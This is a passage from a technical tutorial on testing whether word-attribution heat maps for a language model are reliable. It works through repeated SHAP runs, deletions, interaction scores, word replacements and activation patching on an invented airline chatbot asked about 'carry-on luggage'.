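With the new quantity, the sampled estimates of the Shapley values are 1.48 for "luggage", 0.60 for "suitcases" and 0.52 for "carry-on". "Suitcases" no longer ranks first, but it still ranks above "carry-on".

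### Step 2: Repeat the calculation

That estimate averaged each word's effect over only ten random orders of adding the words. Four more runs of the same size, and one much larger run, give these scores:

| Run | "luggage" | "carry-on" | "suitcases" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10 orders) | 1.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2 (10 orders) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 (10 orders) | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 4 (10 orders) | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
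| 5 (10 orders) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 (1,000 orders) | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

"Carry-on" outranks "suitcases" in every run except the first. The score for "carry-on" varies because, in this invented model, the word adds only 0.1 when it comes before "luggage" and 1.5 when it comes after. In run 1, it happened to come after "luggage" in three of the ten orders. "Suitcases" would outrank "carry-on" in about 17% of runs with ten orders, but only about 0.2% of runs with 100. An unstable score can be an early sign that a word's effect depends on another word.

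Comparing rankings is better than comparing the sizes of the scores. Between runs 1 and 2, two scores moved by only 0.28 each, yet "carry-on" replaced "suitcases" in the top two. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem across five SHAP runs on the same model and input. For one refused loan, two runs gave top-three lists of reasons with nothing in common. The paper used tabular data, and much of the randomness came from sampling other rows to fill in missing features, so its rates of disagreement may not apply to deleted words.

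LIME has a similar weakness. *S-LIME* (2021) describes running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run picked five features, but only three appeared consistently. The paper proposes a way to choose the number of perturbations automatically. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports some instability on text classifiers too, in tests with 1,000 to 7,000 perturbations.

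Integrated gradients doesn't use random perturbations, so the equivalent check is to use more steps along the path. More steps don't always help. On OLMoE, Nguyen found that going from 20 steps to 50 raised the median gap between the sum of the scores and the real change from 56% to 121%. The gap is also a weak predictor of how good the ranking is, since its correlation with performance on a deletion test was only −0.26.

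An attribution map can be stable across runs and still be wrong. One of the SHAP variants that Hwang and colleagues tested replaces the sampled rows with a few cluster averages. Its scores varied less between runs, but they could be far from those calculated with all the data.

### Step 3: Delete the phrase, then each part

The next step is to delete words, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measure the effect on the choice between "No" and "Yes".

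| Deleted words | Score after deletion | Drop from 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "carry-on luggage" | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| "carry-on" | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| "luggage" | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| "suitcases" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| all three words | −1.0 | 2.6 |

A negative score means "Yes" is more likely, so deleting the phrase reverses the answer, while deleting "suitcases" doesn't. The phrase has more than three times the effect of "suitcases", which the original map didn't show.

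Deleting all three words together tests whether "suitcases" can substitute for the phrase. If it could, the drop would be larger than the sum of the separate drops, 2.0 and 0.6. The drop is 2.6, which equals that sum, so "suitcases" can't substitute for the phrase.

Deleting a word to test its effect is most useful when the word has a low attribution score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows why that inference is unsafe for features that vary continuously. For a single word, running the model once more without it shows the effect of the deletion.

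Deletion can leave odd text, however. Without the phrase, the traveller's message ends with "I only have". Without "luggage", it ends with "I only have carry-on", which many English speakers would understand. A better model would probably still answer "No", so the drop of 1.9 suggests that this model depends too heavily on the noun.

### Step 4: Compute the interaction

These deletions are enough to calculate the interaction between the two words. It is the sum of the drops from deleting each word separately minus the drop from deleting the whole phrase, or 1.5 + 1.9 − 2.0 = 1.4.

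This step matters because a different model can produce the same heat map without combining the words. In the model above, "carry-on" alone adds 0.1, "luggage" alone adds 0.5, and the two together add 2.0. In another model, "carry-on" alone adds 0.8, "luggage" alone adds 1.2, and the two together also add 2.0.

| | Combining model | Adding model |
|---|---|---|
| "carry-on" alone adds | 0.1 | 0.8 |
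| "luggage" alone adds | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Both add | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shapley value of "carry-on" | (0.1 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.8 | (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8 |
| Shapley value of "luggage" | (0.5 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.2 | (1.2 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.2 |
| Interaction | 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.4 | 2.0 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 0 |

The two word scores are enough to predict the effect of any deletion in the adding model, but not in the combining model. Anyone who relied on them for the combining model would expect deleting "carry-on" to leave a score of 0.8, a fairly confident "No", but the actual score is 0.1, which is close to undecided.

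Repeating the calculation with probabilities is a useful check, because the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. If "No" and "Yes" are the only options, the interaction is +0.28 for the combining model and −0.06 for the adding model, so the conclusion holds here. An interaction near zero isn't a fault in itself, because a model that took nearly everything it needed from "carry-on" would also have one and would still answer this traveller correctly.

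Testing one suspected pair takes four versions of the prompt, but searching all 23 words for unexpected combinations takes far more. Butler and colleagues used two to eight times $n \log_2 n$ runs for $n$ units, which would mean roughly 210 to 830 runs for this prompt. In their tests, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important, so for a longer phrase it makes sense to start with the smaller combinations.

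### Step 5: Replace words and predict the result

Replacing words keeps the sentence natural and tests whether the reply depends on the meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a particular way. The traveller's prompt allows both kinds of test. The scores below are for the combining model.

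| Replacement | Expected answer | Score | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "carry-on" → "checked" | "Yes" | −1.2 | "Yes" |
| "luggage" → "bags" | "No" | 1.5 | "No" |
| "suitcases" → "shoes" | "No" | 1.1 | "No" |

The model passes all three. The new suitcases shouldn't affect the answer, but replacing them lowers the score by 0.5, so the model relies somewhat on a related word, though not enough to change the reply.

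Suppose instead that the score with "checked luggage" were 1.3. The chatbot would then tell a passenger with checked luggage to skip the bag drop. A map with a high score for "luggage" and a low one for "carry-on" might describe that model accurately, and improving the map wouldn't help the passenger.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the model combines the words. The adding model would get the same −1.2 if "checked" lowered its score by 2.0. A harder prompt would expose the adding model, such as one with "My sister has checked luggage" inserted before the traveller's own sentence. The answer should still be "No", but if "checked" has the same effect wherever it appears, and we ignore the extra "luggage", the adding model's score falls from 1.6 to −0.4 and it wrongly answers "Yes".

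Someone has to choose each replacement with its meaning in mind. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) automates the choice by swapping each token for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and averaging the effects. For "carry-on", that average could again mix the effect of "hand" with that of "checked".

### Step 6: Look inside an open model

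If we have access to the model's internals, we can use activation patching to check whether it joins the words before using them, as small models do with some idioms. We run the model on a version of the text that says "checked-in luggage" instead of "carry-on luggage". The two phrases probably have the same number of tokens, so "luggage" should keep its position. Then we copy the hidden state at "luggage" from the original run into this one.

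Suppose the altered prompt scores −1.2 and copying the state raises the score to 1.1. This restores 2.3 of the 2.8 points that separate the two prompts, which suggests that this one state contains most of what the model uses from the phrase. If copying it restores only 0.2 points, later tokens are probably getting information from "carry-on" directly.

An effect in the first few layers is stronger evidence that the model is joining words into a phrase than an effect that appears only in the last few layers. But even a large early effect doesn't prove that the model treats the phrase as a unit.

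### Closed models and random responses

The first five steps work on a closed model, and they are straightforward if the service returns probabilities. Otherwise the user has to sample replies and count how many begin with "No".

Estimating the interaction by counting replies takes many samples. For the combining model, the four prompt versions needed to calculate the interaction would produce "No" about 83%, 53%, 43% and 40% of the time. With 100 replies to each, the estimated interaction would be 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.09. With 20 replies to each, the standard error would be 0.21, and the result could easily be due to chance.

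Always taking the model's most likely answer removes the randomness but creates a worse problem. The combining model would say "No" with the full phrase, "No" with "luggage" alone, and "Yes" in the other two cases. If "No" counts as 1 and "Yes" as 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The adding model would say "Yes" only when both words were missing, so its interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With these scores, the combining model would seem to treat the words separately, and the adding model would seem to treat them as substitutes.

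Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, studied how random replies affect Shapley values, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The scores are guaranteed to sum to the total change in the output only if each version of the prompt has the same output every time it enters the calculation. Saving one reply per version and reusing it restores the guarantee and, for ten words, cuts the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. But they acknowledge that this makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging several fresh replies reduces the noise but doesn't make the sum exact. They also prove that a word with no effect scores zero, but only if the sampled outputs are identical with and without it, so an irrelevant word can get a small score by chance.

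For replies that don't begin with "No", one can compare whole texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where they are available. They found that BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's embeddings, came closest to the ranking that log-probabilities give. It could be a poor choice here, though, because "you can go straight to security" and "you can't go straight to security" share nearly all their words.

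Rauba and colleagues collect many replies to the original prompt and to a changed one. They measure how similar the original replies are to one another and to the replies to the changed prompt, then calculate an effect size and a p-value. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They took this as confirmation that the model was stable, which goes too far because a small sample can miss a real effect. They also found a correlation of only 0.14 between word rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of that difference may be noise, but it is a good reason not to use one model's heat map to diagnose another.

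### From results to a diagnosis

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Suitcases" leads for the whole reply but not for "No" against "Yes" | The wrong question was asked | Choose the response tokens and alternative that matter, and report them with the map |
| The top words change between runs and settle with more perturbations | The estimate is noisy | Use more perturbations, show the range of each score, and don't rank words whose ranges overlap |
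| The ranking is stable, the interaction is clearly positive, "checked" reverses the answer and "bags" doesn't | Single-word scores cannot express the phrase | Score the phrase as a unit and report the interaction beside the word scores |
| The ranking is stable, deleting "suitcases" matters more than deleting the phrase, and "checked" doesn't change the answer | The model relies on related words | Reword the prompt or retrain the model on examples that contrast "carry-on" with "checked", then repeat step 5 |

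More than one diagnosis can apply. The airline's original map was computed for the wrong question, the first corrected estimate was noisy, and the final word scores still couldn't show the interaction of 1.4.

Some results are inconclusive. If the interaction changes sign between probabilities and log-probabilities, or is smaller than its sampling error, these tests can't show whether the model combines the words. If "checked" and "bags" both reverse the answer, the model may be reacting to any change of wording, so it would help to try several more replacements before concluding that it misunderstands the phrase. If the interaction is near zero but the model passes every replacement test, including the one about the sister, it may rely only on "carry-on", or it may combine the words only on untested prompts.
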